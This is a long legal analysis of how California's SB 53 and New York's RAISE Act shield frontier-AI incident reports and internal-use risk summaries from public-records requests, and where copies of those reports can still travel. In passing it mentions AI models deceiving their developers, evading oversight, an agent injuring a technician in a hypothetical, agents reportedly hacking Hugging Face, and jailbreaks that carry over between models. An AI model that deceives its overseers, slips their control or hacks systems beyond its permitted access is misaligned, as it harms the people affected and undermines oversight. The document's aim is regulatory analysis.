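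Suppose again that a user reports a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, this time to New York. The Department of Financial Services (DFS) has announced that members of the public will be able to report critical safety incidents once the law takes effect, according to the Bot Mutiny news blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Many of those reports will probably describe less serious problems. The DFS office could remove the sender's name and medical details for privacy, but it might well have to release the rest. Requesters in New York may therefore learn more from the public's complaints about AI than requesters in California.

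Subdivision 6 also does not cover records that the DFS office writes itself. The Freedom of Information Law protects much of the advice and opinion in an agency's internal documents, but not "statistical or factual tabulations or data". The court decided *Gould*, the 1996 case about police reports, partly on this distinction. A staff member's view on whether a company had handled an incident badly would probably stay private, but a monthly tally of incident reports would be much harder to withhold.

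SB 53 exempts reports from California's entire Public Records Act, but New York's clause exempts them only "from disclosure" under the Freedom of Information Law. The rest of that law still applies, including the department's duty to keep a subject list of all its records, even those it can withhold. The list does not have to identify individual reports, so it would not show which company had an incident.

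### Copies held by other agencies

The DFS office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. Section 1422(5)(a) also exempts "any report transmitted from the office to another governmental entity." SB 53 has no such clause, so a California agency holding a forwarded report would have to argue that the exemption still applies, though it would probably succeed.

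The attorney general is likely to hold the most important copies. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. If the DFS office sends that unit an incident report, the unit can withhold it without having to show that disclosure would interfere with an investigation. The clause doesn't cover the unit's own correspondence with the company, so the unit would need an ordinary exemption to withhold that.

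Subdivision 5 covers reports that come "from the office", but does not mention copies that a developer sends directly to another agency. The agency could still argue that subdivision 6 applies, since the developer had submitted the same report to the DFS office.

The clause also has no force outside New York, because the Freedom of Information Law binds only New York's state and local bodies. If the DFS office sent a report to a federal agency, the federal Freedom of Information Act would govern that copy. If it sent one to another state, that state's records law would apply. This would matter if New York adopted the proposal in Narayan (2026), *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, that states exchange confidential reports through a platform financial regulators already use.

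A court would almost certainly hold that "any report" excludes the DFS office's annual summary, which the office must send to the governor and legislative leaders. Read in isolation, the phrase would cover that summary, but it appears in a subdivision about sharing incident reports and internal-use summaries. The same context suggests that "report" includes the internal-use summaries, even though the subdivision's earlier sentences mention them separately from the incident reports.

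### Who may see internal-use summaries

Section 1422(2)(b) requires the DFS office to take "all reasonable precautions" so that only "personnel authorized to know the information" can access reports related to internal use. California's rule limits access to employees whose work requires it. New York's is looser on its face, because access depends on whom the office authorizes, and the provision sets no test for deciding. The office could authorize a few analysts or a much larger group, arguably including people who work elsewhere in the department, since the act does not define "personnel".

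A member of the public is not "personnel" under any reading, so a developer could argue, as one could in California, that the rule forbids the office from publishing a summary.

Only the DFS office has a duty to limit access. If it sends a summary to the attorney general, the copy is probably exempt from records requests, but the act doesn't restrict which of the attorney general's staff may read it. The DFS office could ask for restrictions before sharing the summary.

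### A reference to the wrong section

Subdivision 6 exempts a report of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send summaries of those assessments to the state is in section 1422(2). The full text of section 1421, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, covers what developers must publish, when they may redact it, and what false statements they may not make. It doesn't require anyone to send anything to the DFS office.

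The mismatch probably arose when New York's drafters adapted California's SB 53. SB 53 puts the duty to send summaries in its transparency section, and its exemption correctly refers to that section. The New York drafters moved the duty into their reporting section but apparently forgot to change the reference. New York's official bill text has the same wording as the published statute, so the publisher did not introduce the error.

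A lawyer for the DFS office could still argue that "pursuant to section 1421" describes the assessments instead of the report. Under section 1421, a large developer's safety framework must describe how the company assesses risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. The developer must also follow its framework. An assessment that follows the framework is therefore made under section 1421, even if the developer sends the summary under section 1422. This reading would exempt most summaries. But section 1422(2) requires a summary of "any assessment", so the exemption might not cover summaries of assessments that the framework did not provide for, such as a one-off study after a surprising test result.

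A requester would answer that "pursuant to" must describe the report, because it does so in the first half of the same sentence. Section 1421 doesn't require anyone to report internal-use assessments to the state, so on this reading the exemption covers no summaries. The requester would cite *Fink v. Lefkowitz*, the 1979 decision on reading exemptions narrowly, and could also cite *Capital Newspapers v. Burns* (1986), in which the Court of Appeals required clear evidence that the Legislature intended a record to be confidential.

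The requester would probably lose. Courts try to avoid readings that leave half a sentence without effect, and the rest of section 1422 is strong evidence that lawmakers wanted the summaries kept confidential. Developers must have a way to submit them "confidentially", and the office must limit who reads them. The requester's reading would also make the attorney general's copy of a summary exempt under subdivision 5 while leaving the original open at the DFS office, which makes little sense. In *Burns*, the court accepted that a statute can create an exemption without mentioning the Freedom of Information Law, as long as the intention is clear. A judge could therefore find that section 1422(2) protects the summaries even if the reference in subdivision 6 has no effect.

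To respect both the narrow-reading rule and the Legislature's apparent purpose, a judge could exempt summaries of assessments that a developer made under its framework and require the office to show that a disputed summary covers such an assessment. Developers could make this easy to show by identifying the relevant part of the framework in each summary.

If a court found a gap, the DFS office could not fill it with a regulation. In *Zuckerman v. New York State Board of Parole* (1976), an appeals court held that an agency's regulation is not a "statute" that can exempt records from disclosure. The Legislature would have to correct the reference by changing "twenty-one" to "twenty-two". Until then, developers could rely on the exemption for trade secrets and commercially harmful information. The Freedom of Information Law lets a company request that protection when it submits a document. The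 agency must then notify the company and consider its objections before releasing the document, but the company has to prove that the protection applies. A cautious developer might make the request with its first summary.

### No exemption for employee reports

New York has no counterpart to California's exemption for covered employee reports because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. The original March 2025 bill did have them, and the New York State Senate's print of it lists a section on the "protections, rights and obligations of employees". Lawmakers removed that section before passing the bill in June, and the 2026 rewrite did not restore it.

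AI workers in New York can still report their concerns. The state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, protects employees and independent contractors from retaliation when they report certain dangers to public health or safety. In September 2026, the attorney general's office publicized a portal where tech workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

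Whether the public could obtain such a report would depend on where the employee sent it and what it described. If an engineer used the DFS office's public channel to report a critical safety incident, subdivision 6 would probably exempt the report. If the engineer told the attorney general that the company was ignoring its own safety framework, no AI-specific exemption would apply. The attorney general could withhold details that would identify a confidential source, invade someone's privacy or interfere with an investigation, but might eventually have to release the rest.

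This gives the public a better chance of seeing an employee's allegations in New York than in California, but it gives the employee less certainty of staying anonymous. On a small safety team, a description of the problem may be enough to identify who reported it, and the employee has to trust the attorney general's staff to recognize that before releasing anything.

### Rules the DFS office could write

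New York's law leaves more room for change than California's, because section 1429 gives the DFS office general power to make rules under the act, while SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power. Section 1429 also lets the office "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that they would help safety and transparency, such as information after a critical safety incident or the transmission of safety frameworks to the office.

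The word "publication" matters because the exemption limits what people can request from the state but does not stop a developer from publishing its own information. For example, the DFS office could require a developer to post a short notice once it has fixed the flaw behind an incident. People could then learn that the incident had happened without requesting the report.

A developer might challenge such a rule in court. The statute allows the office to "consider" additional requirements, which is weaker than "adopt", although the statute's preceding sentence allows it to adopt rules. The developer could also cite *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which the Court of Appeals struck down statewide smoking restrictions because health officials had made policy choices that belonged to the Legislature. That argument would be strongest against a rule that made developers publish the incident reports,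 since the Legislature chose to exempt those reports. A rule requiring only a brief notice would be easier to defend.

New reporting rules could also create records that the exemption does not cover. Subdivision 6 protects incident reports submitted under section 1422, but the office might require follow-up reports under section 1429, and a requester could argue that those are not exempt. The office could reduce that risk by treating follow-up information as an amended incident report. Section 1422 already allows amendments but makes them voluntary.

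New York agencies must normally publish a proposed rule at least 60 days before adopting it. If the office publishes a proposal after early November 2026, it cannot adopt the rule before the act takes effect unless it uses an emergency procedure.

### Registration and the public list

The state's best-documented preparation so far is registration. The DFS office, officially the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened an online portal on 10 November 2026 for large frontier developers, which must register by 1 January 2027. Spangler reported that Governor Hochul had announced the office's first full-time hire only in September. Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former compliance chief at an AI security company, became its deputy director. Bot Mutiny found in November that the portal required a login and that the state had not announced which companies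 had registered.

Some of this information will become public. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires each large developer to file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement must give:

- the company's legal identity and every name it does business under;
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices;
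- its major owners;
- three contacts for questions from the government.

A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, as well as anyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50 percent or more. Companies must renew their statements every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

The DFS office must publish a list of the developers that have filed statements. The list may not include the contacts' details, but the law doesn't specify whether it must include ownership or addresses. If the office leaves those out, anyone can request the statements, because subdivision 6 does not exempt them. The office might still redact some owners' names for privacy or commercial reasons.

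New York will publish a list of the large developers that have registered under the act, and California has no equivalent. New York's list will not show which developers have reported an incident. It will also omit smaller frontier developers, even though they must report incidents too.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Records covered | Incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and covered employee reports | Incident reports and, despite the doubtful cross-reference, probably internal-use risk summaries |
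| Copies held by other agencies | No separate clause, but the exemption probably follows the report | Expressly exempt if the DFS office sent them |
| Access limits | Internal-use reports only, for employees whose work requires access | Internal-use reports only, for personnel authorized to know the information |
| Employee reports | Exempt if SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect them | No separate exemption |
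| First annual summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

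## Where the information can still go

The exemptions stop people from getting a report through a public records request, but officials in both states may send reports to other parts of government, where a different records law may apply. Once a year, each state must also summarize the incidents it has reviewed. Companies must publish some safety documents and may publish more.

### Who in government may see a report

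In California, Cal OES and the attorney general may each send incident reports and covered employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". That power is in subdivision (e) of SB 53's reporting section, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces. Sharing is optional, and the law sets no deadline for it. Officials don't have to notify the developer or record their reasons.

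When officials send a report, they must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, but they may still send it if a risk is serious. For example, Cal OES could send federal weapons experts a report containing trade secrets if it decided they needed the details to protect the public.

The list of risks leaves out the privacy of an employee who reported a concern. This looks like an oversight, because the California Legislature told the attorney general to protect "confidentiality of a covered employee" when preparing a separate annual summary. The attorney general can still remove a name before forwarding a letter, but the sharing clause doesn't require it.

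Local governments are not on California's list of recipients either. A city police department that wanted to read the report on an incident in its own city would have to persuade Cal OES to release it voluntarily.

The case for letting Cal OES release incident reports to the public is stronger than the case against it. Lawmakers explicitly limited access to internal-use reports but not to incident reports. A developer could argue that the list of recipients rules out public release, because lawmakers had no reason to name recipients if officials could already give an exempt report to anyone. But the clause also makes officials weigh the four risks before sharing, so it has a purpose even if the list is not a limit. A cautious lawyer at Cal OES might still treat the list as a limit until a court ruled on it.

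California's sharing clause does not mention internal-use risk summaries. Lawmakers may have forgotten to update the clause in September 2025, when they replaced publication of the assessments with confidential summaries. Or they may have left the summaries out on purpose, since industry groups were demanding strong safeguards.

Cal OES could probably still show a summary to some outside officials. The statute limits access to "personnel with a specific need to know the information" but doesn't specify whose personnel. A lawyer in the attorney general's office who was investigating whether a company had submitted a false summary would have an obvious need to read it. A legislative committee that wanted the summaries for general oversight would have a weaker claim.

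New York's clause is broader. The DFS office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", which would include a city police department or another state's regulator. The text, in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), suggests several things for the office to consider:

- how severe the incident was;
- whether the risk is continuing;
- legal or regulatory obligations;
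- the need to coordinate with others;
- the availability of information.

California officials must consider four risks when sharing a report, including the risk to a company's trade secrets. New York's office "may consider, at its discretion" the same four. An official who ignored trade secrets when sharing a report would therefore break California's provision but not New York's.

These differences would complicate the interstate exchange that Narayan proposed. New York could send California both kinds of document, but "appropriate state agencies" in SB 53 most naturally means California agencies, so Cal OES has no clear authority to send anything back. A New York report might also lose its protection in California, because the state's exemption covers incident reports submitted to Cal OES under SB 53, which may not include a copy from another state's regulator. Cal OES might then have to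 defend a refusal to release the report under trade secret law or the general balancing test.

### Which records law applies to a copy

A copy that stays within California's executive branch is still subject to the Public Records Act, and the exemption probably still applies. Sharing it with another agency should not waive the exemption, especially if that agency agrees to keep the material confidential. If it agrees, Counsel Stack's *California § 7921.505* limits access to people whom the head of that agency has authorized in writing. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to get such an agreement before it shares a report, but getting one would be prudent.

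An incident report is less certain to stay confidential when the Legislature holds the copy. SB 53 exempts reports from the Public Records Act, but that act does not apply to the Legislature or its committees, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes in *Legislative bodies*. The Legislature is instead covered by the Legislative Open Records Act of 1975, which applies to any writing about the public's business that the Legislature has "prepared, owned, used, or retained", according to Counsel Stack's *California § 9072*. An incident report sent to a committee would fit that definition. *Government Code section 9073*, published by Public.Law, allows anyone to inspect a legislative record unless an exception applies. For Assembly records, a requester writes to the chair of the Rules Committee, which normally answers within three days during a session, as the California State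 Assembly explains in *Legislative Open Records Act*.

The Legislature would probably win a dispute over its copy of a report, even if the requester argued that SB 53's exemption doesn't cover that copy because it names only the Public Records Act. Counsel Stack's *California § 9075* lists the exceptions to the legislative records law, including one for records "the disclosure of which is exempted or prohibited" by other state or federal law. SB 53's exemption fits that description reasonably well. The Legislature may also withhold most correspondence with individual members and records of its own investigations, so a report attached to a letter to one senator would be especially hard to get.

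Legislators could still reveal what they read in incident reports. SB 53 sets no penalty for a recipient who makes a report public, and a committee could question a company about its report in an open hearing. Cal OES would presumably consider this when weighing the risk to trade secrets.

The gap is smaller in New York because its Freedom of Information Law covers the Legislature as well as state and local agencies. The RAISE Act's exemption for forwarded reports therefore applies if the DFS office sends a report to a legislative committee.

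A federal agency could withhold its copy of an incident report only under an exemption in the federal Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts classified information, trade secrets, confidential commercial information and some law enforcement records. It also exempts material that another federal statute specifically protects, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't qualify because they are state laws. They also don't cite this exemption, as statutes enacted since late 2009 must. An agency could still withhold much of a report as confidential commercial information, but it would have to justify doing so based on the report's contents.

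The federal Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so a requester would have no right under it to a copy that Cal OES had sent to a congressional committee.

| Who holds the copy | Law that governs requests | Effect of the state's AI exemption |
|---|---|---|
| California state agency or Governor | California Public Records Act | Probably still applies |
| California Legislature | Legislative Open Records Act | Disputable, but other exceptions may apply |
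| New York agency or Legislature | Freedom of Information Law | Applies if the DFS office sent the copy |
| Federal agency | Freedom of Information Act | None |
| Congress | No general records request law | None |

### Reporting under a federal standard instead

The option to follow a federal standard could let a developer satisfy California's incident-reporting rules without sending California a report. Cal OES would first have to adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Whichever it designates must have reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require any report to the state.

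A developer uses this option by declaring its intent to Cal OES. It then complies with SB 53's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates SB 53. The developer can withdraw its declaration. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

New York copied this arrangement but requires that the DFS office receive a copy of each federal incident report when the original goes to federal authorities. In California, Cal OES might have only the developer's declaration.

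The declaration is not an incident report, so the exemption wouldn't cover it, and a requester could probably use it to learn which companies had chosen to report to the federal government. But the incidents could be missing from California's annual summary, which covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. Cal OES could reduce the problem by designating only a federal standard under which states receive copies. It could also decline to designate any standard, since designation is optional, or ask the DFS office for copies.

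Developers that use the federal option would still send internal-use summaries to both states, because California's duty to send them is in a section the option doesn't cover and New York limits the option to incident reporting. But in both states, a federal standard could replace the 24-hour warning of imminent danger as well as the ordinary incident report. The phrase "substantially equivalent" leaves some room for a federal rule with a different deadline or recipient.

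Neither state appears to have designated a federal standard as of early December 2026. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* discussed designation as a future possibility in September. Cal OES mentions no designated standard on its reporting page, and New York's provision does not take effect until January.

There may also be no suitable federal standard to designate. The Governor of California's office, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), called the predominant federal approach "voluntary". A voluntary program could still qualify, since both state laws accept guidance documents, and a developer that opted in would have to follow the guidance or violate state law. But the guidance would need incident-reporting standards about as strict as the state's.

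Morrison Foerster says the option could also act as a "safety valve" by making courts less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly overrides the state laws. Illinois's broader version also covers safety frameworks and independent audits.

### The annual summaries

California's first public account of the incidents reported under SB 53 is due on 1 January 2027. From then on, Cal OES must report every year, in "anonymized and aggregated" form, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its previous report. The first report should cover all of 2026, because there is no earlier one. An incident that Cal OES has not finished reviewing might not be included until the next annual report.

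Cal OES must leave out of its report anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that another law prohibits it from disclosing. It sends the report to the Governor and the Legislature, and the public will be able to read it. A state agency that submits a report to the Legislature must also post it on its own website, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 9795*. Each member of the Legislature receives a summary of up to one page, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 9795*.

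The Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's legal office, must keep a public online list of the reports that agencies owe, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. The list already has an entry for the AI report, the California Legislature's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, with a due date every January. Cal OES had filed nothing there by August 2026. Cal OES does file other reports this way, and the California State Assembly's *Record of State and Local Agency Reports* (2026) includes one on a grant program from July 2026. A missing AI report would therefore be easy to notice.

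California's attorney general must also produce a separate annual summary of covered employee reports, starting on 1 January 2027. The same rules apply, except that the attorney general must also leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. The summary covers only reports that the attorney general has reviewed, so an engineer's complaint to a manager or a federal agency would not be counted unless someone told the attorney general. A low number could therefore mean that employees had few concerns, or that they raised them elsewhere.

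New York's first summary is due a year later, on 1 January 2028. It must include anonymized and aggregated information about incidents, recommended changes to the law, relevant developments, and "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety". This last category could be the most useful to the public, because New York's office could use it to describe patterns in developers' assessments of the risks of their internal models, as long as it left out trade secrets and the other sensitive material that California also excludes. California's summary covers only incidents, so it need not mention those assessments.

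The New York office sends its summary to the governor, the majority and minority leaders of both legislative houses, and the senior members from each party on two technology committees. The RAISE Act doesn't require the office to post the summary online, but the office could choose to. The public should also be able to get a copy by request, since the exemption for incident reports almost certainly doesn't cover the summary.

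| | Cal OES | California attorney general | New York DFS office |
|---|---|---|---|
| First summary due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Subject | Incidents reviewed | Covered employee reports reviewed | Incidents reviewed and wider developments in frontier AI safety |
| Recipients | Governor and Legislature | Governor and Legislature | Governor, legislative leaders and senior members of two committees |
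| Must post online | Yes | Yes | No |

### A hypothetical year with two incidents

A summary is hard to make both anonymous and informative when very few companies report. Suppose there are eight large frontier developers, no smaller developer reports anything, and Cal OES reviews two incidents in a year. In one, an AI agent running laboratory equipment gets out of control and injures a technician in May. In the other, a model used inside a company deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

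Cal OES publishes one line about each of the two incidents, giving the month and whether the report arrived on time, but not the company's name. Without other information, a reader who considered all eight companies equally likely would have a one-in-eight chance of guessing which one was behind either incident.

But suppose a newspaper covered the laboratory injury in May and named the developer, Company C. The summary shows only one loss-of-control incident, also in May, so readers can be nearly certain that it refers to Company C. If the same line shows that the report was late, they also learn that Company C missed the deadline, which the newspaper had not reported. Combining incidents into yearly totals does little to prevent this when a total includes only one incident.

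The deception incident is harder to trace because nobody outside the company saw it. But if Cal OES mentioned that the model was unreleased, and only two of the eight companies were known to use unreleased models, a reader's chance of guessing the company correctly would rise from one in eight to one in two. Company C filed only one report, so unlike the public, it could tell that the other incident happened at one of its seven competitors.

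Statistical agencies often deal with this problem by hiding small counts. If Cal OES hid every number below five, its table for the hypothetical year would look like this:

| Kind of incident | Actual number | Published number |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights, causing death or injury | 0 | Hidden |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | 0 | Hidden |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | 1 | Hidden |
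| Deception of the developer | 1 | Hidden |
| Total | 2 | Hidden |

Printing the zeros would not solve the problem, because readers would know that each of the two hidden rows contained at least one incident. To fill all four rows, the state would need at least five incidents of each kind, or 20 in a year. That is an average of two and a half per company, for events that mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe.

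SB 53 doesn't set a minimum count, and a table with no numbers arguably wouldn't meet the duty to report information about incidents. Cal OES could publish only the total, or describe the causes and lessons without dates. It could also add a running total covering several years. At two incidents a year, that total would pass five in the third year, but the public would have no number until then.

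How much the states can publish depends on what "anonymized" means, and neither state's law defines it. If it means only that Cal OES must remove names, the office could publish both lines in the example. If it means that no reader may be able to identify a company by combining the summary with other sources, Cal OES would have to remove most of the detail about the laboratory injury. Oddly, under the second reading, the state could reveal less about an incident the more the press had covered it.

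### What companies must publish themselves

The two laws require companies to publish much more about their safety plans than about their safety incidents. In California, a large developer must post a safety framework on its website covering ten topics, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An incident that led the company to rewrite its safeguards could become public this way, although the justification might be vague.

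Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and, in California, with each substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, intended uses, supported languages and similar facts. Large developers must also include their risk summaries and describe other steps they took under their frameworks. They may put all this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies commonly publish with a model.

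A company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that it uses only internally. Giving outside testers access mainly to evaluate a model doesn't count as a release. For an unreleased model, the public may see only the company's general framework, while the state gets a summary of the specific risk assessment.

Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Both states require companies to describe and justify their redactions. In California, a redaction must be necessary for one of those purposes, and the company must keep the unredacted information for five years, which would let the attorney general seek it in an investigation. New York also has a recordkeeping requirement for redactions, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

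Readers learn more under these rules than under the exemption for incident reports. Someone reading a redacted framework can see that a passage is missing, read the company's reason, and challenge it. When a company files an incident report with the state, the public may not know the report exists.

Neither exemption stops a company from publishing its own incident report. Narayan links to one example, OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident in which its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In California, such an account would be subject to SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban doesn't require a company to mention every incident. Even if a company publishes an account, the report it filed with Cal OES remains exempt, so readers have no right to see that report and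 check the account against it.

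## The reasons given for secrecy, and whether narrower rules would serve them

The California Constitution required lawmakers to justify SB 53's exemption in writing. Their one-sentence finding, in section 6 of the act, was that incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports may include details that, if released, could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident.

Some reports would plainly be dangerous to release, such as one describing a flaw that attackers could still use. But the exemption covers every report, including one with only a date and two harmless sentences. The Legislature did not find that most reports would contain dangerous details, or that officials would be unable to remove them.

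The history of the finding suggests that lawmakers gave little thought to each kind of document. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed an almost identical sentence that listed summaries of auditors' reports instead of internal-use assessments. An audit summary would have described in general terms whether a company had followed its own safety protocol, so it was unlikely to contain anything dangerous. When lawmakers later dropped the audits and made the internal-use assessments confidential, they replaced the summaries with the assessments in the sentence but cited the same danger.

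Courts usually defer to legislative findings, so this weakness probably doesn't threaten the exemption's validity. It does leave open whether a narrower exemption would have been enough.

### Reasons from outside the statute

Other arguments for secrecy come from industry letters, committee analyses and policy research. None of them appears in section 6.

Industry groups stressed security and trade secrets. In July 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies compared publishing detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank posting a blueprint of its security cameras, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, warned that even a company's explanation for a redaction might expose its strategy or a vulnerability. Both objected to documents companies would have to publish themselves, but a detailed account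 of a safety failure could raise the same concerns.

The argument about employees came mainly from the committee, which assured readers that the state's annual summaries would not reveal who had made a report.

The candor argument is that companies will tell the state more if the public can't read what they write. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) makes one version of it, arguing that disclosure laws need clear confidentiality rules to assure companies that their intellectual property will stay private. It also says governments should be able to release information to the public where appropriate.

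New York's reasons are harder to document. Its lawmakers took the exemption from SB 53 and may have accepted California's reasoning too. The closest thing to a statement of reasons in the RAISE Act is the list of risks, such as those to trade secrets and national security, that the DFS office may consider before sharing a report.

When Governor Hochul signed the first version of the act, she addressed a related fear that a report could be used against the company that filed it. According to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she wanted companies to be able to distinguish in their reports between what they controlled and what third parties controlled. That could make reporting less risky for companies without hiding anything from the public.

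### The California Report and the aviation example

SB 53 draws heavily on the work of a group of experts that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), notes that some incident-reporting systems allow confidential or anonymized reports to encourage reporting. Its example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration.

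They also cite evidence that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and suggest that legal protections for those who report, or other incentives, could help. Elsewhere they write that reports "can be made confidential" to protect proprietary information, and suggest that agencies might share anonymized findings with other companies.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend compulsory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users. They do not specify which reports should be confidential, or recommend that the state withhold companies' mandatory reports from the public. They list the public among the possible recipients of summarized information. They also argue that disclosure is much more likely to produce accountability when journalists, researchers and civil society groups can use it.

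The aviation system is a poor model for SB 53's exemption. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report to it voluntarily, often about their own mistakes. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database, so the public can read what happened without learning who reported it.

The procedure for serious accidents is different. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates and publishes its findings. Congress barred the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages but left them open to the public. SB 53's incident reports are more like these accident notifications, since companies must file them and most concern events that have already hurt someone.

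### Danger to the public or to the response

The official reason for secrecy assumes that a report contains something an attacker could use and doesn't already know. This could be true of an incident report about stolen model weights, if it revealed what investigators had learned about the thieves, or of an employee's letter about an unfixed security flaw. It is less likely to be true of a short report that a model had lost control of a machine and injured someone.

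Internal-use summaries fit only half of the finding. They might describe dangerous capabilities, but there may be no incident whose response could suffer.

Most incident reports should become less dangerous to release once the company has fixed the flaw and investigators have finished. But instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous, and a flaw may exist in several companies' models. Bommasani and colleagues note that a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, often works on other models. A report could therefore help attackers even after the company that filed it has fixed the problem.

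They recommend handling this risk through timing and level of detail. They say general information about risks can be public, but companies that can fix a specific vulnerability should hear about it before everyone else. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted this passage in September 2025 as a warning against disclosure, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But the passage supports telling the affected companies first, "prior to broader disclosure", which implies that broader disclosure will follow.

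SB 53 already has a narrower rule for similar risks, which lets companies redact the safety documents they publish. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented redaction as the way to protect companies' intellectual property. Lawmakers could have told Cal OES to redact incident reports in the same way.

A state official redacting a company's report might not recognize which details are sensitive, as the company would. Asking the company to propose redactions would solve much of that problem, as long as an official made the final decision.

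### Trade secrets

The trade-secret argument is strongest for internal-use summaries, which could reveal what a company's next model can do months before competitors would otherwise find out. But once the company releases the model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that model, and much of the reason for secrecy disappears.

Incident reports are less likely to contain trade secrets, because none of the four required items calls for technical methods. A company can usually report that a model deceived it without disclosing how it trained the model. The report might still embarrass the company, but information is not a trade secret just because it is embarrassing. The July industry letter blurred this distinction when it warned that abuse of the whistleblower provisions could affect a developer's "trade secrets, intellectual property, and reputation".

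A real trade secret can keep its value long after an incident is over, so trade secrecy may justify withholding a passage for years. It rarely justifies withholding the whole document. Bommasani and colleagues argue that publishing information a company's competitors already know does the company little harm. They favor disclosing sensitive information to a government that can keep it secure.

### Employees' identities

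The argument for protecting employees applies almost entirely to employee reports, since the company files the other documents. It is strong for those reports because on a small safety team the facts alone may identify the author. Someone who reports a concern could also face retaliation long after the company has dealt with the concern, or struggle to find another job in a small industry.

Redaction may therefore not be enough, and a blanket exemption is easier to defend for employees' reports than for incident reports. Its main flaw is that SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to release a report even if the employee who wrote it consents. Employees could give their own copies to a reporter, but SB 53 wouldn't protect them from retaliation for doing so.

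### Candor when reporting is compulsory

Companies must report critical safety incidents whether or not the public can read the reports, so the state may not need to offer secrecy to get them.

Federal courts have considered a similar question under the Freedom of Information Act. In *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reasoned that disclosure would presumably not stop the government from obtaining information that businesses had to provide. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the same court let the commission withhold safety reports that a nuclear industry group had provided voluntarily. It also recognized that the government still has an interest in the reliability of information it requires.

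The nuclear commission publishes the event reports that power plants are legally required to file, but some voluntary reports under nuclear regulation are confidential. SB 53 exempts both compulsory and voluntary reports from public records law.

Supporters of secrecy can reply that reporting under the AI laws is less compulsory than it looks, because each company decides whether an event qualifies. An event must meet several conditions at once to count as a deception incident. Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define and that a company may need more information to tell whether an event shows increased risk. A company worried about bad publicity could conclude that the risk had not "materially" increased, and outsiders would probably never know.

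The company also decides how much to write, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements doesn't require it to state the cause of a failure.

The penalties may be too small to overcome this reluctance. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and a smaller share for the biggest developers. A company might reasonably expect bad publicity to cost more than the fine. A promise of secrecy may matter even more to smaller developers, which face no fine.

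Keeping incident reports secret removes only some of a company's reasons to withhold information. The attorney general can still read the report and sue. An injured person can also seek the report through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other. In *Marylander v. Superior Court* (2000), a California appeals court held that an exemption from the Public Records Act does not by itself protect a document from discovery. Even with the exemption, then, a company that mainly fears lawsuits has good reason to write as little as possible.

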